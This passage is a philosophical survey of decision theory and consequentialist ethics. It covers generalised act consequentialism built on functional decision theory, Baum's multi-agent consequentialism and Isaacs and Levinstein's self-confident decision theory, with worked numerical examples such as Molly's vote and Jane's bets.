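The commitment reading also gives up the claim that one-boxing is rational. A commenter on the post, apparently Wei Dai, objects that this concedes too much before anyone has ruled out a theory on which people should simply do what is rational at all times. Another commenter thinks that little of philosophical interest remains without this claim, since causal theorists already accept that an agent who could choose an algorithm and then follow it should choose one that one-boxes. Schmied recommends the commitment reading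 mainly as a way to explain FDT's advice to sceptics and doesn't think it ultimately works. Schmied later defends the metaphysical claims it was meant to avoid, in the same series of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*.

Whether FDT is a rival to CDT also depends on how precisely its defenders have stated it. In a podcast interview, Hilary Greaves complained that nobody had written up functional, timeless and updateless decision theory with the rigour found in work on CDT and EDT. She was unsure whether they were competitors to those theories or just intriguing ideas that might lead to a competitor.

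Joyce proved a representation theorem for CDT, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility in the causal sense. According to Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that this theorem can easily be adapted to FDT. Schwarz objects that the theorem assumes an agent who supposes an act is certain, under that supposition, that she performs it. This can fail under FDT, because an agent who supposes that FDT recommends refusing a blackmailer should expect that nobody will blackmail her, and then she will have nobody to refuse.

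The formula in the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* partly answers Greaves's complaint. But functional theorists have no general way to find the right graph, so they can test the first premise only on problems where it is already clear what depends on the agent's decision function, as in Topper's games.

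## Generalised act consequentialism: asking what happens if everyone like me decides this way

Functional decision theory (FDT) might be useful in ethics even if causal theorists are right about what is rational for a self-interested agent. In *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, Greene and Levinstein argue only that FDT is a good basis for a moral theory that takes seriously the question "What if everyone did that?" They call their theory generalised act consequentialism (GAC). They don't try to prove that Aomame should cooperate with her twin.

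### Free riders

According to act consequentialism, an act is right if no alternative has better consequences, or better expected consequences when the agent is uncertain. Greene and Levinstein describe a voter, Molly, who thinks Stephen would do more for people's welfare as president than Leopold would. Getting to the polls is inconvenient, and her vote is very unlikely to decide the election, so act consequentialism seems to imply that she should stay at home. But if enough of Stephen's supporters stay at home, he loses.

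Marcus Singer argued in 1955 that if it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, then nobody ought to do it. He called this the generalisation argument. It differs from universalisability, the principle that what is right for one person is right for any similar person in similar circumstances. Act consequentialism satisfies universalisability, since it prescribes the same act to every supporter in Molly's position, but it doesn't follow the generalisation argument, because what it prescribes doesn't depend on what would happen if they all did the same.

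An act consequentialist can reply that a small chance of deciding an election may be enough to justify voting. If Stephen's victory would add 50,000 units of welfare and voting would reduce Molly's welfare by 1 unit, she should vote as long as her chance of casting the deciding vote is above 1 in 50,000. The objection therefore works only for elections in which her chance is smaller than that.

An act consequentialist can also recommend a habit of voting, since a criterion of rightness need not serve as a decision procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, no serious philosopher now defends calculating the consequences of every act. People often lack the information, gathering it can be more trouble than the decision is worth, they make biased mistakes, and they might stop trusting one another if they decided this way. Greene and Levinstein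 want to change the criterion itself, which still counts staying at home as right if Molly can see that voting would do less good this time.

### Why 90 per cent?

Rule consequentialists judge acts by rules, and they judge rules by the consequences of people accepting them. In Brad Hooker's influential version, set out in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised it, counting the burdens of getting them to do so. Hooker takes an overwhelming majority to be 90 per cent.

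Hooker doesn't use 100 per cent because if everyone had internalised the code, there would be nobody to deter, so rules about deterring offenders through punishment would have costs and no benefits. Supposing that 10 per cent of people reject the code gives those rules a purpose, but so would supposing that 5 or 20 per cent do. Michael Ridge described the figure as "pulled out of thin air". Hooker said that his worry about what counts as an overwhelming majority was one of two reasons why he didn't fully endorse his own theory.

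Other rule consequentialists have tried to avoid choosing a figure:

- Ridge averages a code's expected value over every level of acceptance.
- Holly Smith takes each code at the level where it does best, so a code worth 10 at 60 per cent acceptance beats one worth 9 at 95 per cent.
- Dale Miller asks which code it would be best to teach everyone, whatever share of people end up accepting it.

Greene and Levinstein think these proposals have moved away from the question that motivated rule consequentialism. When Molly asks what would happen if everyone stayed at home, she is thinking about this election and the people who could vote in it, not about the effects of teaching children not to vote.

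### Changing the decision theory

Act consequentialists once had a similar difficulty with uncertainty. In an example that Greene and Levinstein adapt from Frank Jackson, a doctor can give her patient a drug that relieves a skin condition or one that will very likely cure it but might kill him. If she follows the principle "do whatever will probably turn out better", she chooses the dangerous drug. She could add an exception for possible disasters, and then more exceptions for new counterexamples. Expected utility theory makes the exceptions unnecessary because it weights each outcome by its probability. Greene and Levinstein think that rule consequentialists are still adding exceptions, and that a suitable decision theory would make those unnecessary too.

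GAC still evaluates acts, and it is compatible with any view about which outcomes are good. Write v(a, s) for the moral value of the outcome that act a has in state s. Then:

GAC: EV(a) = Σ Pr(MyAlg(input) = a □→ s) × v(a, s)

This is the FDT formula with moral value in place of the agent's own utility. To evaluate staying at home, Molly supposes that her decision procedure returns "stay at home" and that people with sufficiently similar procedures stay at home too. She holds everyone else's choices fixed, except where her act causally affects them.

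The similarity parameter, sim, determines which procedures count as similar enough. At one extreme, an ethicist links Molly only with people who use exactly her procedure. There are probably no such people outside thought experiments, so GAC would usually agree with ordinary act consequentialism. At the other extreme, the ethicist links her with every decision procedure, on the grounds that they are all mathematically related when described abstractly enough. Greene and Levinstein expect most settings to fall in between. For example, sim might link Molly with Stephen's supporters who face roughly the same constraints, or with all potential voters.

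### An election with numbers

An invented election shows how much depends on this setting. Suppose Stephen has 1,000 supporters and 600 people will vote for Leopold. Stephen's victory is worth 50,000, and each vote for him costs the voter 1. Molly knows what the supporters outside her linked group will do. The total value in three cases is:

| Supporters linked with Molly, including her | Other supporters | Linked group votes | Linked group stays at home |
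|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 50,000 − 1,000 = 49,000 | 0 |
| 500 | 500 stay at home | −500 | 0 |
| 200 | 800 vote | 50,000 − 1,000 = 49,000 | 50,000 − 800 = 49,200 |

If all 1,000 decisions are linked, Molly should vote. If only 500 are linked and the others stay at home, Stephen loses either way, so she should stay at home. If 200 are linked and the other 800 vote anyway, Stephen wins either way, so she should also stay at home. When she is uncertain about the others, she should vote if 50,000 times the probability that her group decides the election is greater than the number of people in the group.

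In the last case, GAC permits 200 people to free ride on the other 800. Someone who asks "What if everyone did that?" would probably object that the 200 aren't doing their share. GAC can support this objection only by linking the 200 with the 800.

Greene and Levinstein accept the corresponding result in a case about a boycott. Jimmy enjoys a soft drink made by LexCorp, whose mine is making local people ill. The company would close the mine only if a large boycott made it unprofitable, and digging slightly less would not help anyone. An act consequentialist who uses causal decision theory (CDT) reasons that buying one can makes no difference, so he buys it. If GAC links Jimmy with many other customers, he compares what happens if they all keep buying with what happens if they all refuse, which may well close the mine, so he refuses. If sim links him with only a few people, he buys the drink.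 Greene and Levinstein say a consequentialist should expect this, because sometimes the true answer to "What if everyone did that?" is that the consequences would still be the best available.

### Why not use evidential decision theory?

Molly's vote is evidence that similar people will vote, so evidential decision theory (EDT) can also recommend voting. Greene and Levinstein give two arguments against basing the moral theory on EDT.

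In one example, Molly believes that Stephen will probably win only if a severe economic depression is already inevitable. The depression would do more harm than either candidate could do good. Voting for Stephen would be evidence that people like her will do the same, that he will win, and so that the depression is coming. Under EDT, she should therefore not vote for him, even though her vote can't cause a depression. Under GAC, she ignores the correlation between her vote and the depression, because the depression doesn't depend on what her decision procedure returns, but she still considers the correlation between her vote and other people's.

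A defender of EDT could use the tickle defence. Perhaps the economic conditions that lead to a depression also make voters anxious, and anxious voters prefer Stephen. Once Molly has noticed her own anxiety, she may learn nothing more about the economy from her vote. But this reply depends on how the conditions influence the election, whereas GAC gives the right answer as long as the depression doesn't depend on how people like Molly decide.

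In the other argument, Molly is certain that Stephen's other supporters will vote. Her own vote then gives her no evidence about theirs, so under EDT she should stay at home. Greene and Levinstein object that people who generalise want to do their part even, or especially, when they know that others will do theirs.

If Molly is certain that the other 999 supporters will vote, then with the figures above the total is 49,000 if she votes and 49,001 if she doesn't, so she knows that voting will make the world worse by 1. GAC still recommends voting, but to reach that recommendation she has to suppose that the other 999 would have stayed at home if she had. GAC therefore does require her to set aside something she knows, as FDT does when it recommends leaving a visible thousand dollars in the transparent Newcomb problem.

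This is a serious problem for a consequentialist. In *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, Nair says that consequentialism entails the "Compelling Idea", the claim that an act is right if it has the best outcome. GAC contradicts this claim if the outcome of Molly's act is whatever the act would cause. Greene and Levinstein can reply that the outcome also includes what similar people would decide. But critics of rule consequentialism have long complained that a theory that aims at the most good shouldn't recommend acts known to produce less, and they can say the same of GAC. Hooker answered them by saying that his theory's basic aim is to match and tie together our moral convictions, not to maximise the good. If defenders of GAC gave that answer, they would find it harder to present GAC as act consequentialism with a better way of calculating.

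How often GAC has this drawback depends on who else knows what Molly knows. The formula sets her procedure's output for one input, which includes her certainty about the others. If she alone has seen a reliable forecast, the other supporters have different information. A setting of sim that takes this difference into account leaves them out of her group, and she stays at home, as she would under EDT. But if all 1,000 have seen the forecast, they share the input. If their rule were to stay at home whenever they were certain that the others would vote, they would all stay at home and the forecast would be wrong. Molly therefore has a better reason to vote when they have all seen it, since the forecast is reliable only because people like her don't follow that rule. This makes the argument against EDT more convincing when all the supporters have seen the forecast than when only Molly has.

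### Pebbles on a beach

Greene and Levinstein also think that GAC handles changing circumstances better than rule consequentialism does. In one of their cases, a visitor to a beach wants to take a pebble home. Taking one pebble makes no difference, but if a great many people each took one, they would spoil the beach and damage its ecosystem. While the beach has few visitors, a rule consequentialist may favour teaching people to feel free to take a pebble. If crowds unexpectedly gain access two generations later, people who have learned this rule will ruin the beach. A more detailed rule could make an exception for crowds, but detailed rules are harder to teach, which counts against them in Hooker's calculation.

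A follower of GAC decides based on her current beliefs about how many people like her will visit the beach and want a pebble. She may take one if she thinks there are few such people, but she leaves the pebbles alone if she learns that there are many. The time and effort needed to teach this reasoning to anyone else are irrelevant.

Rule consequentialists can fairly answer that some flexible rules are easy to teach, such as "take one only if there is plenty for everyone". Act consequentialists can question the case itself. If taking a pebble never does any harm, it is hard to see how taking ten thousand could. At least some of those pebbles must make a difference, and a visitor should consider the chance that hers is one of them. Baum (2025), in *Doing Wrong with Others*, has a similar doubt about cases where harmless acts supposedly add up to harm, so he leaves them out of his account of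 collective action.

### Umberto and the need for policies

In a more complicated case, Umberto is deciding whether to have children. He thinks about half the population is similar enough to him for their decisions to depend on his. He expects the other half to have one child each on average, and he holds their choices fixed. If more than a third of the people in his half have children, there will be an environmental catastrophe. Greene and Levinstein conclude that GAC should recommend that Umberto have children only if his desire for them is among the strongest third in his group.

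This is a sensible answer, but it doesn't follow from the formula, which considers only one output for one input. Some invented figures make the difficulty clear. Suppose the linked half consists of 300 people, 100 each with a strong, moderate or weak desire for children. Having children is worth 9 to someone with a strong desire, 5 to someone with a moderate one and 1 to someone with a weak one. The catastrophe costs 10,000 and happens if more than 100 of them have children. The totals are:

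| Who has children | Total value |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Only people with a strong desire | 900 |
| Only people with a moderate desire | 500 |
| Only people with a weak desire | 100 |
| Everyone | 1,500 − 10,000 = −8,500 |

If any two of the groups have children, the total is at best 1,400 − 10,000 = −8,600.

Suppose sim gives all 300 people the same output. Umberto then compares everyone having children (−8,500) with nobody having them (0). As a result, nobody has children, and they miss out on the 900 that was available.

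Suppose instead that sim links only people with equally strong desires. What Umberto should do then depends on what he expects the other groups to do. If he has a strong desire and expects the people with a weak desire to have children, then having children himself would bring the total to 900 + 100 − 10,000 = −9,000, whereas not having them would leave it at 100, so he doesn't have children. By the same reasoning, the people with a weak desire conclude that they should have children, and the group ends up with only 100.

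To reach 900 reliably, Umberto has to compare whole policies, such as "have children if your desire is strong, and otherwise don't", so GAC needs the policy version of FDT. Greene and Levinstein say in a note that this version matters for certain coordination problems, but they use the simpler, single-output formula because it is easier to explain. The beach example also needs policies. If the beach could spare a few hundred pebbles, all the linked visitors might have to take none under the single-output formula, while a policy could let the keenest collectors take one each.

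When applied to policies, GAC comes closer to rule consequentialism, because it selects a rule by what would happen if a group of people followed it. But it leaves out what it would take to teach the rule, and it relies on Umberto's current beliefs. It also holds fixed the choices of people outside the group, which is an advantage in dealing with punishment. A follower of GAC assumes that thieves who don't reason as she does will go on stealing, in whatever numbers she actually expects. Rules for deterring them therefore keep their value, and she doesn't have to stipulate that 10 per cent of the population reject the code.

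### Has the arbitrariness gone?

GAC has no acceptance rate, but an ethicist still has to set sim. In the invented election, the number of linked supporters determines whether Molly should vote, so the setting can matter as much as Hooker's 90 per cent. Greene and Levinstein consider it a virtue of the theory that the ethicist can choose the level of generalisation "that matches our moral convictions". But Hooker also relies on moral convictions. Perl, in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, quotes him as saying that the best argument for rule consequentialism is that it matches and ties together our moral convictions better than its rivals do. If convictions can justify a setting of sim, it isn't clear why they can't justify 90 per cent.

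People who ask "What if everyone did that?" mean different groups by "everyone". Molly, for example, doesn't mind if Leopold's supporters stay at home. Greene and Levinstein can point out that sim lets an ethicist pick out the people she means by their situation and their way of reasoning, which is less arbitrary than applying one percentage to every moral question.

But this flexibility makes it harder for GAC to explain why free riding is wrong. If Molly may choose the group herself, she can choose a small one whenever it is raining. If the ethicist chooses a large group because it seems wrong for Molly to stay at home, that choice can't give much independent support to the view that staying at home is wrong. To avoid this circle, the ethicist would need one account of similarity that gives plausible answers across many cases, and Greene and Levinstein don't provide one.

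In FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, the dependence between two agents is supposed to be a fact, and an agent who gets it wrong can lose money by cooperating with a stranger who defects. When an ethicist sets sim according to her moral convictions, there may be no such fact, and the consequences that GAC counts may never happen. Suppose the ethicist links all 1,000 of Stephen's supporters, but 500 of them have never reasoned about voting in anything like the way Molly does and will stay at home whatever Molly does. GAC assigns Molly's decision to vote a value of 49,000, but at most 500 supporters vote, Stephen loses, and their effort is wasted.

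Rule consequentialists face what Derek Parfit called ideal world objections, which can also be raised against GAC when sim is set in this way. If everyone accepted the rule "never use violence", things would probably go very well, but it doesn't follow that people should be pacifists when others are violent. Hooker, Ridge and Smith respond by considering worlds in which only some people follow the rules, but Abelard Podgorski argues that this misdiagnoses the problem.

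Gideon Rosen shows how a merely possible pattern of behaviour can distort a moral theory. He imagines a gremlin who will cause a disaster if everyone agrees on a moral code, unless they agree on the brutal code of the Roman aristocracy under Caligula. Such agreement will never happen, so the gremlin never acts. Yet some forms of rule consequentialism imply that his existence makes it permissible to beat slaves. Perl regards objections of this kind as legitimate and tries to answer only those in which the gremlin actually carries out his threats.

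A similar gremlin can create a problem for GAC in Molly's election. Suppose he will burn down the capital if all 1,000 of Stephen's supporters vote. Fifty of them will stay at home whatever the others do, so the capital is safe. If the ethicist treats all 1,000 decisions as linked, GAC implies that Molly should not vote, because it counts a fire that can't happen. If the ethicist links only the 950 decisions that do depend on one another, GAC implies that she should vote, and Stephen wins.

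GAC therefore avoids these objections only if sim follows the facts about who decides like whom. But people vote out of habit, party loyalty or a sense of duty, and few may reason as Molly does. If the linked group is small, it will rarely change the result of an election or the profits of a mine, and GAC will permit much of the free riding it was meant to forbid. A larger group would produce the verdicts Greene and Levinstein want, but GAC would then be counting consequences that might not follow from anyone's decision.

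### Multi-agent consequentialism

Baum tries to solve the problem of collective action without a similarity parameter. He asks whether people who all act rightly are guaranteed to bring about the best results they could achieve together. Ordinary act consequentialism doesn't seem to guarantee this. In a case he takes from David Killoren and Bekka Williams, Moe and Larry have promised to carry a piano upstairs by noon. The job takes two people, and both men are lying on the couch. If Larry isn't going to help, Moe would only strain himself by trying, and the same is true of Larry if Moe isn't. Each seems to be doing the best he can given what the other does, although together they could have kept their promise.

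Baum objects to judging Moe's choice by assuming whatever Larry in fact goes on to do. In his view, the immediate consequence of Moe's act is a new decision situation for Larry, and a moral theory needs a way of evaluating that situation. Baum compares several methods and prefers one that allows people to choose at random. Each combination of acts, c, has a probability that depends on how likely each person is to do their part. The expected value for the whole group is:

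EV = Σ Pr(c) × v(c)

An agent acts rightly if her choice probabilities are part of an assignment of probabilities to everyone that maximises this value. Baum calls this theory multi-agent consequentialism. Under it, both Moe and Larry should help. If they decide at the same moment to stay on the couch, both act wrongly, and if one decides first, he is the one who acts wrongly.

Random choice matters when people in identical positions ought to do different things. In Baum's example, a sailor called Clumsy is drowning, and two others, Mikel and Laika, can each jump in or fetch a buoy. If one jumps and the other fetches the buoy, they save him, which is worth 3,000. If both fetch the buoy, he drowns, which is worth −3,000. If both jump, all three die, which is worth −9,000. Mikel and Laika can't coordinate, and nothing distinguishes them, so a moral theory has to give them the same advice. If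 each jumps with probability p, the expected value is:

−9,000p² + 3,000 × 2p(1 − p) − 3,000(1 − p)²

This is highest when p is 1/3, where it equals −1,000. They then have a 4/9 chance of saving Clumsy and a 1/9 chance of all dying. Baum concludes that no theory of this kind can guarantee the best result whenever everyone does what is right.

Greene and Levinstein's formula for GAC excludes random choice. If Mikel and Laika are linked and each must either jump or fetch the buoy without randomising, then under GAC both should fetch it, and Clumsy drowns. If GAC allowed a procedure to return a probability, it would agree with Baum's theory here. It could also improve the result in the election where all 1,000 supporters are linked. If each voted with a probability of about 0.66, Stephen would almost certainly still win, and the expected value would be about 49,340 instead of 49,000.

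The two theories differ more when some people can't be relied on. A follower of Baum's theory looks for the best pattern of choices for everyone involved and does her part in it. She doesn't have to ask who reasons as she does, or suppose that a fixed procedure returns something else. But if half of Stephen's supporters are certain to stay at home, the others may do their part for nothing. Baum acknowledges that people often fail to act rightly and suggests that a later version of the theory might allow for this, even if it did slightly less well when everyone acted rightly. A follower of GAC can already hold fixed the choices of the 500 who stay at home, provided the ethicist has set sim to exclude them.

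## Self-confident decision theory: acting on one's actual beliefs without knowing them

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks what her decision procedure should return for a given input, which includes her beliefs and desires. But she may not know exactly what that input is. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (2024), Isaacs and Levinstein argue that this ignorance leads followers of both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) into bad choices. To fix both theories, they propose that the agent evaluate her options by her credences conditional on the beliefs, desires and options she actually has, even if she can't tell what these are. They call such theories self-confident.

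### Imperfect self-knowledge

An agent's decision situation consists of her credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. Standard theories use this situation to determine which act is rational, but they don't require her to be certain what it is, and she seldom could be. Nobody can tell by introspection whether their credence in rain is 0.523924357 or 0.523924358. Some people think they want to lose weight more than they want a snack, and are surprised when they eat another cookie.

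The general claim comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who calls a condition luminous if a person can know that it holds whenever it holds. He argued in 2000 that only trivial conditions are luminous. Suppose a woman feels cold at dawn and warms up so slowly that she never notices a change from one moment to the next. At the last moment when she feels cold, her confidence that she feels cold is almost the same as it will be a moment later, when she no longer does. Her confidence is therefore too unreliable to count as knowledge, so at that moment she feels cold but cannot know it. The same argument applies to having a credence above one half, or to preferring one thing to another.

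Selim Berker objected that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold may be more closely connected than this, at least in someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that Berker's principle doesn't cover snap judgements. Their proposal would be pointless only if every agent were always certain of her exact credences.

People can also be wrong about their options, which is even harder to deny. In one of Isaacs and Levinstein's examples, John sees 100 dollars on the sidewalk and bends down to pick it up, but his back gives out and he ends up in hospital. He thought that getting the money was one of his options, but it wasn't. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) holds that an agent's options should contain no information she is unsure of, which would rule out "get the money" as an option for John. But Schwarz also wants the options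 to be detailed enough to distinguish all the acts available to the agent. These demands often conflict, so he proposes adding "virtual" options to the model. Even if this works for acts, John could still be unsure of his credences and utilities.

### Anti-Futility

A rational choice can turn out badly, but Isaacs and Levinstein think the agent's decision situation should never guarantee that it will. Under this principle, which they call Anti-Futility, a rational agent choosing between A and B will not choose A if the facts of her decision situation guarantee that A leads to a worse outcome than B.

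They illustrate it with two bets. Jane's credence that it will rain is 0.5. Someone offers her a bet that pays 2 dollars if it stays dry and costs her 1 dollar if it rains. Its expected value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 dollars, so she accepts. It rains, and she loses. This doesn't violate Anti-Futility, because she could have had the same credences, utilities and options on a dry day.

The second bet is about Jane's own credence in rain, which is 0.5, though she is only 50 per cent sure that it is. She wins 2 dollars if her credence is not 0.5 and loses 1 dollar if it is. The expected value is again 0.50 dollars, so a follower of standard expected utility theory accepts. But Jane's credence in rain is 0.5 in every world where she is in this decision situation, so she is bound to lose.

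Ordinary dominance reasoning would not have ruled out the bet, because in some of Jane's states her credence is not 0.5 and the bet pays. Under Anti-Futility, only the states that fit her actual decision situation count.

A defender of expected utility can say that Jane accepted reasonable odds given what she could tell about herself, and that bad luck in introspection is no worse than bad luck with the weather. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that expected utility maximisation has the better pedigree, but they find it "upsettingly strange" that the beliefs and desires behind a rational bet could guarantee its loss.

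### Two 25-cent bets

An agent who maximises expected utility can also face a pair of offers that make her lose money whatever her decision situation is. Suppose Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 (high) or 0.4 (low). In both cases, she is 50 per cent sure that it is high and 50 per cent sure that it is low. Her credences in the four possibilities are:

| | Rain, high credence | Rain, low credence | Dry, high credence | Dry, low credence |
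|---|---|---|---|---|
| If her credence in rain is high | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| If her credence in rain is low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

She can buy either, both or neither of two bets, each for 25 cents. The first pays 1 dollar if it rains and her credence is low. The second pays 1 dollar if it stays dry and her credence is high.

If her credence is high, she values the first bet at 30 cents and the second at 20, so she buys only the first, which can't pay because her credence isn't low. If her credence is low, she values the first bet at 20 cents and the second at 30, so she buys only the second, which can't pay because her credence isn't high. She loses 25 cents in all four cases.

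A self-confident Jane values the bets by her credences conditional on her actual decision situation. If her credence in rain is high, the first bet is worth nothing to her. The second is worth 40 cents, because her credence that it will stay dry, conditional on her credence being high, is 0.2/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4. She therefore declines the first and buys the second. If her credence is low, the values are the other way round, so she buys the first and declines the second. Her results in cents are:

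| | Rain, high credence | Rain, low credence | Dry, high credence | Dry, low credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Jane | −25 | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| Self-confident Jane | −25 | +75 | +75 | −25 |

She declines whichever bet is bound to lose and buys one that has a real chance of winning.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who buys all of them. By a well-known theorem, nobody can make such a book against an agent whose credences obey the laws of probability. Jane's case doesn't contradict the theorem, because someone who bought both bets would pay 50 cents and might win a dollar. Jane loses because the fact about her that makes a bet look attractive also makes it lose. Isaacs and Levinstein call this a fixed-option Dutch book, since she has the same offers at the same prices in every world.

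According to Isaacs and Levinstein, an agent is open to such a book if she doesn't trust herself. Even if Jane's credence in rain is low, she can suppose that it is high and, on that supposition, still think rain only 40 per cent likely. She then does not defer to her own credence. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that this distrust may be reasonable, since people who don't know what they think may have as much reason to doubt their own opinions as a stranger's. Self-trust is also not enough to satisfy Anti-Futility. As long as Jane has any doubt about her credences, she will bet against them if the odds are good enough, and lose.

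### The self-confident formula

Write D for the agent's decision situation, whatever it may be, and d for the one she is actually in. If acts and states are independent, the standard and self-confident formulas are:

Standard: EU(a) = Σ Pr(s) × u(a, s)

Self-confident: EU(a) = Σ Pr(s | D = d) × u(a, s)

When they are not independent, EDT and CDT each have a self-confident form:

Self-confident EDT: EU(a) = Σ Pr(s | a and D = d) × u(a, s)

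Self-confident CDT: EU(a) = Σ Pr(a □→ s | D = d) × u(a, s)

Here Pr and u are the credences and utilities the agent actually has, and a is one of the acts she can actually perform. She doesn't need to know what d is. Every decision theory maps a decision situation to an act, and the decision situation already fixes her credences conditional on it. The self-confident formulas therefore use no information that the standard ones lack.

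An agent who is certain of her decision situation makes the same choice under either version, because conditioning on something she is already certain of changes nothing. The two versions also agree on matters independent of her decision situation. They differ most over bets on the decision situation itself. Suppose a ticket pays 1 dollar if her credences have certain values, and those are the values they actually have. A self-confident agent will pay anything up to a dollar for the ticket, even if she is unsure what her credences are.

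Self-confidence can also correct a mistake about which options are available. Suppose a man can choose A, B or C but is confident that he can choose only A or B. He thinks A is better if there are two options and B is better if there are three. He will probably choose A if he relies on his unconditional credences. Conditional on the options he really has, B is better, so a self-confident agent chooses B.

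### Good's theorem and its limits

Isaacs and Levinstein argue that followers of standard expected utility theory should themselves prefer the self-confident version. They rely on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Divide the possibilities into cells E, exactly one of which is true. Then:

Σ Pr(E) × max EU(a | E) ≥ max EU(a)

The left side is what the agent expects if, whichever cell is true, she performs the act that is best given that cell. The right side is what she expects from the single act that looks best by her unconditional credences. Philosophers usually take the theorem to mean that free information never has negative expected value. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the theorem doesn't require anyone to learn anything. It compares two sets of credences for making decisions, and the cells can be the possible decision situations.

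The theorem applies to Jane's bets. Suppose her credence in rain is high. By her unconditional credences, her best choice is to buy only the first bet, which she expects to make 5 cents. If she could instead buy the second bet when her credence is high and the first when it is low, she would expect to make:

0.5 × (40 − 25) + 0.5 × (60 − 25) = 25 cents

The 60 comes from her present credences, on which rain is 60 per cent likely if her credence is low. But if her credence really were low, she would use 40 per cent. Both figures lead her to buy the first bet, so the difference is harmless here, though it could matter elsewhere. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that an agent, judging by her actual credences, favours those credences conditional on the truth about her situation, but that she need not expect the same of whatever credences she might turn out to have.

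A more serious limit is that the proof assumes that acts and states are independent. That assumption fails in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, and without it, information can have negative value. For example, an evidential theorist would pay to be blindfolded before facing the transparent boxes. The theorem therefore can't show that followers of EDT or CDT should prefer self-confidence in cases where the two theories disagree.

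Isaacs and Levinstein respond with an argument about accuracy. By any standard measure, an agent must expect her credences conditional on a truth to be at least as accurate as her present ones. They think more accurate credences can't credibly be worse for making decisions, so if EDT or CDT favours the less accurate ones, that theory is at fault.

The argument is persuasive about Jane, since nobody is predicting how she will bet. It is weaker when someone responds to how the agent decides, because accuracy alone doesn't settle what the agent should hold fixed when comparing acts. An evidential theorist who looks into the transparent boxes has more accurate credences than one who wears a blindfold, and she ends up poorer on average. Isaacs and Levinstein can call that irrational, but a functional theorist will answer that accurate credences are harmless and that the mistake is to hold fixed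 everything one has learned.

### Is the advice any use to the agent?

A self-confident agent will bet her life, for the chance to win a nickel, that she is in exactly the decision situation she is actually in. She will win, but she may well expect to die, and she won't be able to explain why she accepted the bet. This conflicts with a widespread view that decision theory is meant to guide action. Frank Jackson argued that a guide to action must be present to the agent's mind, and that the fact that an act would have the best results is not present to it.

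Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theories don't meet Jackson's requirement either. Suppose a woman has a high credence that it will rain tomorrow but almost no idea what that credence is, and someone offers her a bet on rain at even odds. By standard theory, she should accept because her credence is high, but she can't use that advice without knowing her credence. Once agents can be unsure of their own minds, any theory will sometimes recommend acts for reasons they can't identify.

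Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, raises a similar doubt about utilities while discussing an argument by Adam Elga. Suppose a woman knows that she will get a coffee roll if she raises her arm and a Boston Kreme doughnut if she doesn't, but has no information about which she values more. Fusco asks whether expected utility theory can require anything of her. If Isaacs and Levinstein are right, it can, and she should raise her arm if the coffee roll in fact has the higher utility for her. Standard and self-confident theories both give this answer, so any objection to it applies to both.

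A critic might try to make the theory more responsive to the agent's doubts, for example by averaging over the utilities she might have, but options can't be averaged this way. If John is 80 per cent sure that he can pick up the 100 dollars, that doesn't give him the option of picking up 80 dollars.

This reply shows that no theory can always guide an agent, but not that all theories guide her equally well. People usually have a rough idea of how likely they think rain is, but they are much less likely to know their credence in rain conditional on a complete and exact description of their own minds. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that standard theories are sometimes easier to follow, and claim only that they aren't always easier.

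Another objection is that Isaacs and Levinstein's reasoning proves too much. If an agent may act on facts about her mind that she doesn't know, then it seems she may also act on unknown facts about her height, or on every fact there is. They answer that a decision theory takes credences, utilities and options as its inputs, and height isn't among them. But they add that if someone could build an agent whose acts responded directly to its height, it might be a good idea to make that agent "height-confident" too.

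Their example of Hal, a robot servant, relies on the same thought. Hal's designer can choose any decision function for him but lacks the materials to make him certain of his own credences, utilities and options. She can give him a self-confident function, which provides the benefits of self-knowledge even though he lacks it. As with FDT, a critic can object that a good design for a robot need not be a standard of rationality. But self-confidence helps Hal choose better in the situation he is in, while a one-boxing rule helps him through how a predictor treats him. Causal theorists who think that Newcomb's predictor merely rewards irrationality can't say the same about Jane's bets.

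The theory also has to fit an account of what credences are. Some philosophers hold that credences and utilities merely summarise an agent's preferences. On the usual version of this view, anyone who would accept a bet at any odds is certain of winning it, so no one could be both self-confident and unsure of herself. Isaacs and Levinstein answer by adapting Joyce's representation theorem for EDT. They rank separately how likely the agent considers things and what she prefers. The likelihood ranking can include doubts about herself, but the preference ranking ignores every world in which her decision situation differs from her actual one. If both rankings meet certain conditions, exactly one pair of credences and utilities represents her as a follower of self-confident EDT, given a fixed scale for the utilities.

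### The Psychopath Button

In some famous problems, an agent can work out what a self-confident theory recommends more easily than what the standard version recommends. One is Egan's Psychopath Button, in which only a psychopath is likely to press a button that kills all psychopaths. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, the agent, Paul, is also unsure of his own utilities. He actually prefers that the psychopaths die, as long as he isn't one of them, but he thinks he may well prefer that they live.

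Some invented figures show how the two kinds of CDT differ. Suppose Paul's actual utilities are 10 for surviving in a world without psychopaths, 0 for leaving everyone alive and −50 for dying. He thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he is someone who would rather have the psychopaths dead. He believes that 90 per cent of such people are psychopaths and that nobody else is, so his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.09. For a standard causal theorist, pressing is worth:

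0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 50 = 4.6

Not pressing is worth 0, so he should press. Conditional on his actual utilities, however, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9, and pressing is worth:

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 50 = −44

A self-confident causal theorist therefore doesn't press. Paul can reach this conclusion without knowing his utilities. If he would rather have the psychopaths dead, he is probably one of them, and pressing would probably kill him. If he would rather let them live, he has no reason to press. Under standard CDT, he should press only in the first case, and he doesn't know which case he is in.

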